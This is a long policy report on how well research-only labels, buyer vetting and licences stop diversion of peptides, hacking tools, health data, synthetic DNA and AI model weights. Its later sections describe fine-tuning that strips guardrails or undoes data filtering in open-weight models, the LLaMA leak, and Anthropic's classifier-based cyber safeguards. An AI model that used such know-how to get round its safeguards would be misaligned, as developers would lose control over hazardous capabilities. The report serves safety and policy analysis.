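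The FDA does not accept the label at face value here either. BioSpace's *FDA issues warning letters against GLP-1 sellers* reported that the agency issued four warning letters dated December 10, 2024, after concluding from the sellers' websites and social media pages that they were marketing the products for human use. (GLP-1 is a hormone that many weight-loss drugs imitate.) The FDA sent letters to seven more companies in spring 2026, and RAPS's *FDA warning letters target marketers of unapproved weight loss drugs* counted dozens of letters for the same violations over the previous year. *FDA Turns Up The Heat On GLP-1 Dupes* (2026), by the law firm Kelley Drye, noted that sellers had published dosing instructions and testimonials alongside their disclaimers.

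This makes the disclaimer a weak legal defence, but sellers can keep trading without one if nobody takes them to court. Whoriskey followed up 14 companies that had received warning letters mentioning retatrutide since December 2024. In May 2026, 11 were still advertising retatrutide or other unapproved peptides, and eight were still selling retatrutide itself. One was Pink Pony Peptides, which the FDA had warned in March. A month later, a woman associated with the company told customers on TikTok that it was "still in action". The three companies that stopped may have done so because of the letters or for other reasons.

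Prosecutors have brought some cases. In 2019 the Justice Department prosecuted the owners of All American Peptides in New Jersey, alleging that they had used false research-only disclaimers to avoid FDA scrutiny. The FDA sent Paradigm Peptides a warning letter in 2022, and the company replied that its products were not for human use. The FDA sent a second letter in 2024, and prosecutors charged the company in October 2025. In February 2026 the government charged a Florida man with selling retatrutide, while more than 100 companies appeared to be selling it openly.

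If one seller in a hundred faces a penalty, that penalty must exceed a hundred times the seller's profit to make the trade unprofitable on average. The actual risk is unknown because investigations are often secret. A prison sentence may also deter people more than an equivalent fine would. But a seller who saw 11 of 14 warned companies carry on would have reason to think the risk was low.

Whoriskey blames the FDA's leadership for tacitly accepting the trade. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the agency, has called himself "a big fan of peptides" and wants the FDA to end what he calls its war on them. A shortage of lawyers could also explain why the trade continues. The FDA has to work with the Justice Department to seize goods, get an injunction or prosecute, and Joseph Daval, a former FDA attorney, argues that it needs more lawyers and the power to act alone. The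 agency has continued to send warning letters, including to Royal Peptides and Tex Peptides in August 2026 after reviewing their websites.

### Who wants the restriction to hold?

Rohm and Haas had a strong reason to stop diversion, because each pound of industrial plastic that ended up in dentures could cost it a sale at the higher dental price. It also knew its product well enough to consider altering it. Dentists still got the cheap material, so a seller's determination is not enough to prevent diversion when the price gap is that wide.

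A maker of research-only diagnostics earns money on every kit, however the laboratory uses it. The FDA wants laboratories to follow the label, while the maker mainly wants to avoid blame if they don't. In the peptide trade, the seller and the buyer both want the product to be used in people, so the regulator is left to enforce the restriction against the company that put it on the label.

A label is therefore a poor guide to how hard its seller will work to enforce it. A better guide is what the seller loses when a customer breaks the restriction. An AI developer that opens a hazardous capability to vetted users has mixed incentives. It could suffer badly if an approved customer caused a disaster, but it also earns fees from the accounts it approves, and most small breaches would do it no harm.

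Nobody seems to have measured total leakage in any of these markets. The letters about the plastic contain complaints but no tonnage, and Malone mentions "many" laboratories but gives no rate. Whoriskey counted sellers, warning letters and hospital reports, but these counts don't show the number of doses or the share of research-labelled peptides that people inject.

These three cases are also a poor sample of restrictions in general, because they are known for their failures. If a reagent had stayed in the laboratory, there would have been no angry letters or hospital reports. McAfee suggests that a seller estimate how leakage responds to prices by observing it at two different price gaps, but the seller must be able to see the diverted goods. The FDA does not have the peptide sellers' accounts, and the sellers have no reason to publish them.

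## Does vetting buyers stop diversion of software, data and synthetic DNA?

Some sellers vet buyers instead of relying on a label, so a buyer must convince the seller that they are a security tester or a researcher before getting the product. Few of the known failures of these checks involved impostors. More often, copies spread beyond the approved buyers, or an approved user broke the conditions or let a colleague use their login.

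### Cobalt Strike

Security testers use Cobalt Strike, a program dating from 2012, to imitate an intruder in a client's network. Fortra, the cybersecurity company that bought it in 2020, vets customers before selling them a licence. Health-ISAC's *Cobalt Strike takedown effort cuts cracked versions by 80%* (2025) describes how criminals and state-backed hackers use "cracked" copies, which run without a valid licence, to control computers they have broken into.

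Attackers used a cracked copy in 2021 against Ireland's Health Service Executive, an organisation of over 100,000 people. According to Microsoft, the attackers hijacked more than 80% of its IT system before demanding a ransom, and forced the organisation offline. Microsoft also reported that hackers had used such copies over two years to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reported that criminals were downloading pirated and unlicensed versions of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces. Those criminals never applied to Fortra, so Fortra could not turn them away. If an approved customer leaked the first copies, stricter vetting might have prevented the leak, but it could not affect the old versions already in circulation.

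In 2023 Fortra began working against these copies with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare providers share information about cyber threats. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit had previously targeted the servers that control a family of malware. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* explained that this time the unit was helping Fortra remove illegal copies of its own software from servers around the world. HEAL Security's *Cobalt Strike abuse in the wild drops 80%, says Fortra* credits the partners with disrupting over 200 malicious domains and describes their work as part of Operation Morpheus.

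Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) claims that the partners cut the number of unauthorised copies in circulation by 80% in two years. It also claims that "attacker dwell time" in the United States fell to less than a week, which Fortra attributes largely to automated takedown notices sent to hosting companies.

Fortra has a commercial interest in the 80% figure, which covers only observed copies. Criminals who hid their copies better or switched to another tool would no longer be counted, even if they did just as much harm. The Record's headline also describes the fall in copies as a fall in malicious use, although one copy can be used in many attacks.

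A large fall is still plausible, because an attacker who controls other people's computers through Cobalt Strike has to communicate with them through a server on the internet. Defenders can find that server and ask the hosting company to shut it down. But this enforcement happens after vetting has failed, and it has to continue for as long as criminals keep setting up new servers.

### Checks on researchers who want health data

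People who give their health data to a research archive expect the archive to share it only for research. Two large archives, the US Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) and UK Biobank, therefore review each project before granting access.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, runs dbGaP. Under NIH's current agreement, an applicant describes the proposed research in one or two paragraphs. The applicant must be eligible to lead independent research, which excludes students and postdoctoral fellows, and an official authorized to sign for the institution must approve the request. An NIH committee then decides whether the project fits what the participants consented to.

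Approval lasts one year. The researcher may not sell the data or share them with anyone NIH has not approved, and collaborators at other institutions must apply through those institutions. The researcher and institution must report any violation within 24 hours. NIH publishes the researcher's name and project description, so outsiders can compare the project with the researcher's later publications.

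These checks tie each applicant to an institution that could lose its own access. NIH refuses requests that list a recipient without a valid institutional email address, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Using Pitt Email Accounts for NIH Data Requests* (2025).

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, has a similar system. It reviews the researcher's project, and the researcher's institution signs a contract called a Material Transfer Agreement.

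### Violations at dbGaP

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests by July 2018, or about 0.1%. But NIH can count only the violations it learns about, and it relies partly on users to report themselves. If it learned of only one in ten, the true rate was almost 1%.

Many of the 38 cases were clerical or technical mistakes. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes investigators who submitted data from people who had not agreed to broad sharing. In two cases NIH staff swapped the labels on a pair of datasets, so data reserved for non-profit research was released as open to general research.

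In at least seven cases, approved users did research outside their approved request. NIH suspended them for three months, or for six if the research also broke the limits on the dataset itself. Another user put data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. NIH suspended that user for six months and confirmed that the three people had destroyed their copies. Such confirmation is somewhat useful when a scientist is cooperative, but nobody can really prove that they have kept no copy.

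Vetting itself failed only occasionally. Committees approved at least two requests by mistake, and a software bug recorded one refusal as an approval.

A more serious case involved Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University who would have passed almost any check on his identity or employment. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), he made three requests in 2018 for data from a study of about 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area. In the second request, he proposed to study whether ancestry predicts mental health outcomes. In August 2019, he and three co-authors published a paper that claimed to support the view that genetics partly explains differences in average intelligence between African Americans and European Americans.

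Outside academics complained to his university. In May 2021 NIH found that Pesta had done research that his second request didn't cover, uploaded data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands and failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed his access. NIH barred him from dbGaP for three years, which the university's provost called the most serious sanction it had ever given a lead researcher. NIH later found that one of his co-authors, John Fuerst, apparently also had some of the data and refused to destroy them.

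Pesta admitted that the upload was an oversight. He argued that his research focus had changed over time, that his third request had covered intelligence, and that his critics wanted to silence him. The university dismissed him, and in November 2025 the appeals court rejected his claim that the dismissal violated his right to free speech. In 2026 he petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case.

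Outside academics complained because Pesta published his results. They would have had nothing to complain about if a researcher had misused the data without publishing. Even with the complaints, NIH took 20 months to reach a decision after it first questioned Pesta, and it renewed one of his approvals in the meantime.

### The UK Biobank listings

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) checked more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

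The records contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them. It knows of no case in which anyone has identified a participant from its data without that participant's cooperation. But it accepts that a determined person could identify someone by combining the data with public information.

A minister first said that researchers with access to the data had leaked them, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026). UK Biobank's review, published in June, gave a different explanation for two of the three listings. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported data and offered them for sale. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done much the same through a registered researcher's account.

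The remaining case is less clear. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the listing to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but traced the dataset the seller supplied to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. It could not explain the mismatch. UK Biobank also acknowledges that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them.

If those accounts are right, UK Biobank had vetted the account holders in the first two cases but not the people who took the data, so more careful review of the applications would not have helped. Requiring a second proof of identity at login might stop someone who had stolen a password, but a researcher who lends a login can usually lend the second proof too.

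UK Biobank could identify the projects that had received the data, because it can match the coded participant numbers in a dataset or screenshot against its own records. It still has to ask the institution which person was responsible. GSK's bar codes similarly identify a distributor of diverted pills.

### From downloads to secure research environments

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download data to their own computers and required them to delete the data when their project ended. It has since moved most of its users to a secure research environment, where researchers analyse data that stay on servers the provider controls. UK Biobank's version, the Research Analysis Platform, opened in 2021 and became the default for nearly all projects in mid-2024.

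UK Biobank marked the files it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers still needed to export their results, partly because journals require summary statistics. UK Biobank trained them in the rules and told them not to pass off participants' records as results, but it had no system that checked the exported files. It believes the people behind all three listings modified participants' records and then exported them.

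UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it could check exports. It was developing an automated check when the listings appeared, but had left the other data on the platform without one.

After the listings appeared, UK Biobank banned four hospitals and closed the platform to everyone. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, promised daily monitoring and a strict limit on the size of exported files. The June review went further and kept the platform closed until UK Biobank could check exports for participants' records. UK Biobank expects to check exports by hand at first and automate the checks in early 2027.

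The closure also shut out researchers who had done nothing wrong. In *A message for researchers*, posted after the review, UK Biobank acknowledged the problems this was causing and promised a detailed timetable during June.

BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reported that the charity had pledged to carry out all nine of the review's recommendations. The privacy campaigners at medConfidential called the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic" in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*.

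UK Biobank says that once it checks exports, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". That seems reasonable for large files of participants' records, provided the check can distinguish them from research results. The check would not stop an unapproved person from using a borrowed login to read the data on the platform, or from photographing the screen, but copying half a million records that way would be very slow.

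An export check also doesn't protect data downloaded before it was introduced. Under the 2024 rules, researchers who already had data could keep using them until the end of their project's three-year approval. The Second Xiangya project, for example, had downloaded data before the change. UK Biobank now plans to make researchers confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and to audit some of them. Deletion may come too late for some copies. The Next Web reported that an investigation in March 2026 had found the data leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

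NIH has focused on making recipients' computer systems more secure. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) told researchers that the university had paused access to dbGaP while it worked to meet NIH's new standards, which include 110 controls. Stronger security makes theft harder, but it does less to stop an approved user who decides to share the data.

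NIH is also reconsidering its access rules. Between December 2025 and March 2026, it collected comments on a draft policy for controlled data (NIH, *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, 2026). According to PRIM&R (2026), a research ethics association, NIH wants consistent requirements for protecting participants' data, including rules on which data need controls.

A commentary on the listings, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), argues that vetting institutions and researchers "is not enough". The two borrowed logins support this, although the platform's lack of an export check contributed at least as much to the leak.

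### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers. A few sequences could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so many manufacturers check orders before filling them. The US government proposed recommendations for these checks in a Federal Register (2009) notice.

Suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, share a protocol that covers both the sequence and the customer who orders it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A US government framework from April 2024 also covers both. The Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* describes how suppliers look for "sequences of concern" and assess whether the customer is legitimate. They must also keep records and report suspicious orders to the FBI, according to *White House publishes framework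 for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* describes the customer check as aimed mainly at people who order a sequence of concern. This addresses a weakness of research-only labels, which apply equally to harmless and hazardous products. A supplier can fill most orders quickly and focus on the few that might be dangerous. Fortra can't sort its sales this way because it sells every customer a tool for breaking into networks.

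ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the federal health preparedness agency, states that recipients of federal life sciences grants must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the framework. The same condition covers benchtop DNA synthesis machines, since a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering it. Buyers without federal funding can use any supplier.

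Even this limited requirement is now in doubt. The White House rescinded the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. In May 2025, a new order gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In July 2026, almost a year after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so. On its page, ASPR still promises an update once the new framework is available.

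ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that suppliers leave 20% of synthetic DNA orders unscreened. It adds that nobody formally oversees how rigorous the screening is. According to the Center for Health Security, suppliers under the 2024 framework vouch for themselves in a statement that they publish or send to the customer and the funding agency. A supplier that screens carelessly could make the same statement as one that screens well.

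The unscreened fifth may matter more than its size suggests, because dishonest customers have far more reason than honest ones to seek out a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also puts careful suppliers at a cost disadvantage. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) covers a June open letter in which researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. Congress is considering several relevant bills, including the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026.

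Compulsory screening would close the gap in coverage, but suppliers would still check the customer, not the final use. A supplier can confirm that a laboratory exists and that the person ordering works there, but it can't see what the laboratory does with the DNA after delivery or who else gets some of it. Laboratories can also copy DNA, so a later user may never need to place an order. The supplier's records could help investigators find the original customer, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

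The customer check also depends partly on the sequence check. The US standards agency has warned that current screening tools might miss new sequences of concern designed with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a tool missed one, the supplier would have less reason to look closely at the customer.

### Which failures could vetting have prevented?

| Failure | Could better vetting have prevented it? | What else could have helped? |
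|---|---|---|
| NIH committees approved requests by mistake | Yes | A second review before release |
| Suppliers filled DNA orders without screening them | Yes, for customers who would fail a check | A legal duty on every supplier |
| Pesta did research outside his second request | Perhaps, if NIH had questioned his plans more closely | Review of the work before publication |
| Unregistered people exported UK Biobank data through colleagues' accounts | No | Login controls and export checks |
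| UK Biobank data appeared on GitHub | Probably not | Keeping the data on the platform from the start |
| Criminals used old copies of Cobalt Strike | No, once the copies were in circulation | Earlier action against the servers |

Vetting works best against people who would fail the check and have no other source. Once unapproved copies are available elsewhere, a criminal can skip the check and no longer has to deceive the seller or persuade an approved user to help.

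A seller can estimate how soon this is likely to happen. Suppose that each of *n* approved users has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a usable copy in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each user's annual chance of causing a leak, *p*, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 10% with 100 users and 63% with 1,000. If stricter vetting halved *p*, the chance with 1,000 users would fall to 39% in the first year but reach 92% over five years. These numbers are illustrative, and real users' risks are not independent, since one weakness in a platform can affect all of them.

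Vetting can therefore delay the first leak of a widely shared product, but it is unlikely to prevent one indefinitely. Approving fewer users delays a leak longer but shuts out legitimate users. The seller can also keep the product on its own servers. UK Biobank had done this for most projects by 2024, but without a check on exports, users could still export a copy.

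## Can a research-only licence control model weights after download?

A research-only licence can still influence an institution that accepts it and has something to lose, but it does very little to stop anyone else who gets the weights. The people behind the UK Biobank listings had to export records from a server before they could offer them for sale. When a developer lets researchers download a model's weights, they already have the file and can skip that step.

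### What a recipient can do

Carter and Butchello (2026) write in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, that once a developer releases a model in full, a technically capable user with enough computing power can run it, fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choice) and share it without oversight. The user can also remove built-in guardrails. Because the developer can't retrieve the copies, some version of the model will probably always be available.

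None of this requires contact with the developer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with a recent case in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts that misused its models, but a developer has no account to ban when someone runs downloaded weights on their own hardware.

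Legitimate users can benefit from this independence too. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Closed models had blocked some of the work because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing partly that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

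Withholding the weights isn't always enough to control a model. Carter and Butchello point out that someone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, about 46% of the biological models it surveyed share their training data, while only about 23% release their weights. A licence on the weights therefore protects less when the model takes little computing power to train and its code and training data are public.

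### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, under a non-commercial licence focused on research. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the licence was meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and that Meta would grant access case by case to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February. On 3 March, a week after Meta began receiving requests for access, somebody uploaded a torrent of the model to 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

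Meta then asked Hugging Face to remove copies on 6 March, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded LLaMA from another site, and GitHub complied the next day. Neither company waited for a court to decide whether copyright protects model weights, so a takedown request can work faster than a lawsuit. But it works only against a host that wants to obey the law. People who use a torrent send pieces of the file directly to one another, so there is no central host to ask.

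In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak, calling the release "unrestrained and permissive" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. The last question was probably the most useful, because stricter vetting could only have delayed a leak.

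The senators had little evidence of harm at that point. They feared fraud, spam and malware, but the examples they gave were automated Tinder profiles and a chatbot that went offline after giving incorrect answers. The episode is much better evidence that the licence failed to confine the model than that the leak caused serious harm.

Meta dropped the research-only condition in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for many commercial uses under an acceptable use policy that forbids some others. The leak may have influenced this decision, but Meta also had a business reason. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

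The new policy was no easier to enforce. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported that research institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool with potential military applications. Meta's director of public policy responded that any such use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", according to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*. Some experts doubted that ChatBIT was very effective, because its developers had reportedly trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records.

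Reuters relied partly on academic papers about the project. As with Bryan Pesta's use of dbGaP data, outsiders could find the breach because the researchers had published their work. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that Meta also struggles to enforce the ban on military use in its Llama 3 policy, because users can modify a model after its release.

Meta also argued in response to the report, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American ones. If so, the researchers could have switched to another model, and perfect enforcement of Llama's terms would have achieved little.

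In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark to replace Llama in its own chatbots, but anyone who kept the Llama files from March 2023 can still run them.

### What each condition still achieves

A licence has the most effect on people who operate openly. Unlike an anonymous user, a company that builds a product on research-only weights has customers and investors who may ask what licence it holds, and money that the developer could sue for.

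Licence terms also give websites a reason to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. A host could use the same kind of clause to remove a hazardous model. This would make the model harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

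| Condition | While only approved recipients have the weights | After an unauthorised copy spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Research-only term** | The developer can sue a recipient who breaks it | New holders may have agreed to nothing, though websites may remove copies on request |
| **Vetting** | Keeps out applicants who would fail the check | Has no effect on people who never apply |
| **Built-in refusals** | Discourage casual misuse | Discourage casual misuse until somebody removes them |
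| **Right to withdraw permission** | Makes further use a breach of the licence | Leaves every copy working |

### Non-commercial terms for biology models

Some developers now offer wide access to a hosted biology model but restrict who can download its weights. Carter and Butchello described two examples in January 2026. Google DeepMind let anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Users could download the weights if they showed an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and openly provided a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research.

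A non-commercial condition makes more sense as a way to support academic research while keeping the option of charging drug companies than as a safety measure. Like other restrictions based on purpose, it does not measure danger.

However, the motives can overlap. Carter and Butchello report that companies often consider security and potential misuse when they choose such terms. Hosted access protects a developer's revenue and lets the developer monitor use, so readers can't tell from the arrangement alone which aim mattered more.

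The two aims are easier to separate with ESM3. Limiting the open version to academic research restricts the market. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) explains that EvolutionaryScale also excluded a large set of viral proteins from that version's training data. That exclusion targets a hazardous capability directly and applies to academics and companies alike.

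Carter and Butchello would base access on hazard instead of commercial status. They propose four risk levels and would release only the tools at the lowest level fully and openly. Users of the other tools would have to show that they are legitimate, with easier checks for those who accept hosted access. Most biology models fall far short of this. Epoch AI found that, among notable models, 95% of frontier language models had safeguards, compared with only 1.4% of biological models that are not frontier language models.

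### Licence terms that disappear

A restriction can also disappear without anyone intending to break it. When users fine-tune a model or build it into an application, they may attach a different licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "license drift" and try to measure it in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*.

They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face up to April 2025. From these they took 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python code that named them. They analysed the code's structure to check that it loaded a model rather than just mentioning one in a comment. They found 136,375 software repositories that used 6,999 of the models. They then checked whether the licence at each step conflicted with the one before it.

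By their rules, 35.5% of the links between a model and an application contained a conflict. They also applied two other sets of rules, one from the European Union's licensing tool and one from an earlier study of AI software:

| | From dataset to model | From model to application |
|---|---|---|
| **Links compared** | 79,667 | 362,424 |
| **Conflicts under Jewitt and colleagues' rules** | 17.5% | 35.5% |
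| **Conflicts under the EU tool's rules** | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| **Conflicts under the earlier study's rules** | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| **Non-commercial licences that stayed non-commercial** | 20.7% | 6.7% |

The rates at the application stage differ so much mainly because of licences written for AI models, such as those that list forbidden uses. Jewitt and colleagues found that many of these licences require an application to pass on the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. The older rules don't cover this duty. Applications that replaced an AI licence with a permissive one, which allows almost any use, account for 84.9% of the conflicts. Without them, the rate would be about 5%.

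Some of these conflicts may not be real breaches. A program can download a model separately when it runs, so a developer who puts a permissive licence on the program may mean to license only their own code. The figures also cover only the licences, not how people used the models. A student's harmless hobby project could count as a conflict, while a company that secretly sold a service built on non-commercial weights would not appear in the data.

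It is still worrying that few non-commercial terms survive, because a person who finds the application sees a permissive licence and may never learn that the model inside it is restricted. Carelessness probably explains much of the loss, since Jewitt and colleagues' software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts at the application stage.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this explanation. It examined models and applications with permissive licences, which mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Nobody gains much by deleting a notice, yet where a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice. If developers lose notices that are easy to keep, they are unlikely to take much better care of a research-only term.

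Models derived from other models show a similar pattern. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models on Hugging Face and found that their licences tended to change from restrictive and commercial to more open. The paper suggests that market and social pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

There are many models to police. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had licences that forbid certain uses. As the title suggests, developers lack good tools for checking whether users comply.

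### Removing hazardous data before training

A developer can instead try to release weights that lack the hazardous capability. The main method is data filtering, which removes material on a dangerous subject before training. Filtering affects every copy of the weights, including those held by people who have never seen the licence.

Filtering pretraining data can reduce a capability without ruining the rest of the model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful skills.

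For downloadable weights, the harder test is whether a safeguard survives further training by the user. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that language models trained on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology withstood up to 10,000 steps of training intended to undo the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues note that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after the initial training. Those later safeguards are the usual protection on open-weight models, and RAND concluded in 2026 that they are weak.

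Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, studied data filtering in protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins in the data, then tested them on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

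Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The difference grew with model size. As model size increased, the filtered models' predictions about mutations in non-viral proteins improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models' predictions. For viral proteins, they improved only 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. A single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so the filter's protection may be narrower than one would infer from the average.

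Fine-tuning restored almost all the performance lost to filtering with modest computing resources, provided the user had the relevant data. The computing needed rose with the size of the model, so filtering could be a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

These results leave the effect on actual danger uncertain. The team measured how well the models made predictions about viral proteins, not whether they could help someone cause harm. It also tested only one family of models and trained each version once, because training is expensive.

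Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models did not readily learn about one family of viruses from data on others. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so controls would work best on hazardous data that nobody has published yet.

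They also describe a newer technique that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part before release. This produces two models, one with the capability and one without. The developer could publish the safer model and keep the other on its own servers for trusted users. If it let those users download the full model, it would rely on the same kind of promise Meta relied on with LLaMA.

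## How do AI developers restrict hazardous capabilities to approved users?

To keep a hazardous capability from the public, a developer that releases weights has to make a second, safer model, but a developer that keeps its model on servers can run the same model for everybody, with stricter safeguards for some customers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted customers, are the same model with different levels of safeguards.

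### From a blocked request to an approved account

Suppose a security tester at a bank finds a flaw in its payment software and wants to know whether an intruder could exploit it. She starts with a public model, Claude Opus 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic lets anyone use it to search source code for vulnerabilities, but blocks exploit generation, penetration testing and the scanning of binaries (programs compiled into the form a computer runs). When a classifier flags her request, Claude's apps pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards, so she may get a weaker answer or none.

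Her employer can then apply for access through an administrator, who submits one application for the whole organisation. Anthropic aims to answer within two days if the work is defensive and within two weeks if it involves simulated attacks, although high demand has slowed the second kind of review. A bank that asks for the higher level of access but so far qualifies only for the lower level gets the lower level while the review continues.

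Approval applies to an account rather than a person. Under the July 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval covered one organisation ID, so the tester would still have hit blocks if she had used her personal workspace. A company on Anthropic's Team plan can't limit access to a particular workspace or role, so its approval loosens the safeguards for every employee on the plan, including those who do no security work.

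Once access is turned on, the cyber classifiers let more of the tester's requests through. The other classifiers don't change, so if she asked about research biology, she would face the same restrictions as before.

Some uses stay forbidden to everyone. In every tier of its programme, Anthropic prohibits:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
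- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

The last rule catches only people who admit what they are doing. The others prohibit the act itself, and some rule out work that an honest customer might want. For example, a bank might pay a testing firm to flood its website to see whether it stays up, but the ban on denial-of-service attacks, as written, covers that too. Anthropic does not specify which bans a classifier enforces and which rely on the customer's agreement.

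### Withholding a model or unlocking part of it

Anthropic first withheld a whole model from the public. *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), the company's announcement, described Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its strength in coding and reasoning. Withholding it therefore also denied a better programming assistant to people who had no interest in hacking. Anthropic said that it would need safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before it could offer models of this class widely.

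Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated on 2 June that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built sufficiently robust safeguards. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 hands certain requests to a less capable model, including requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it).

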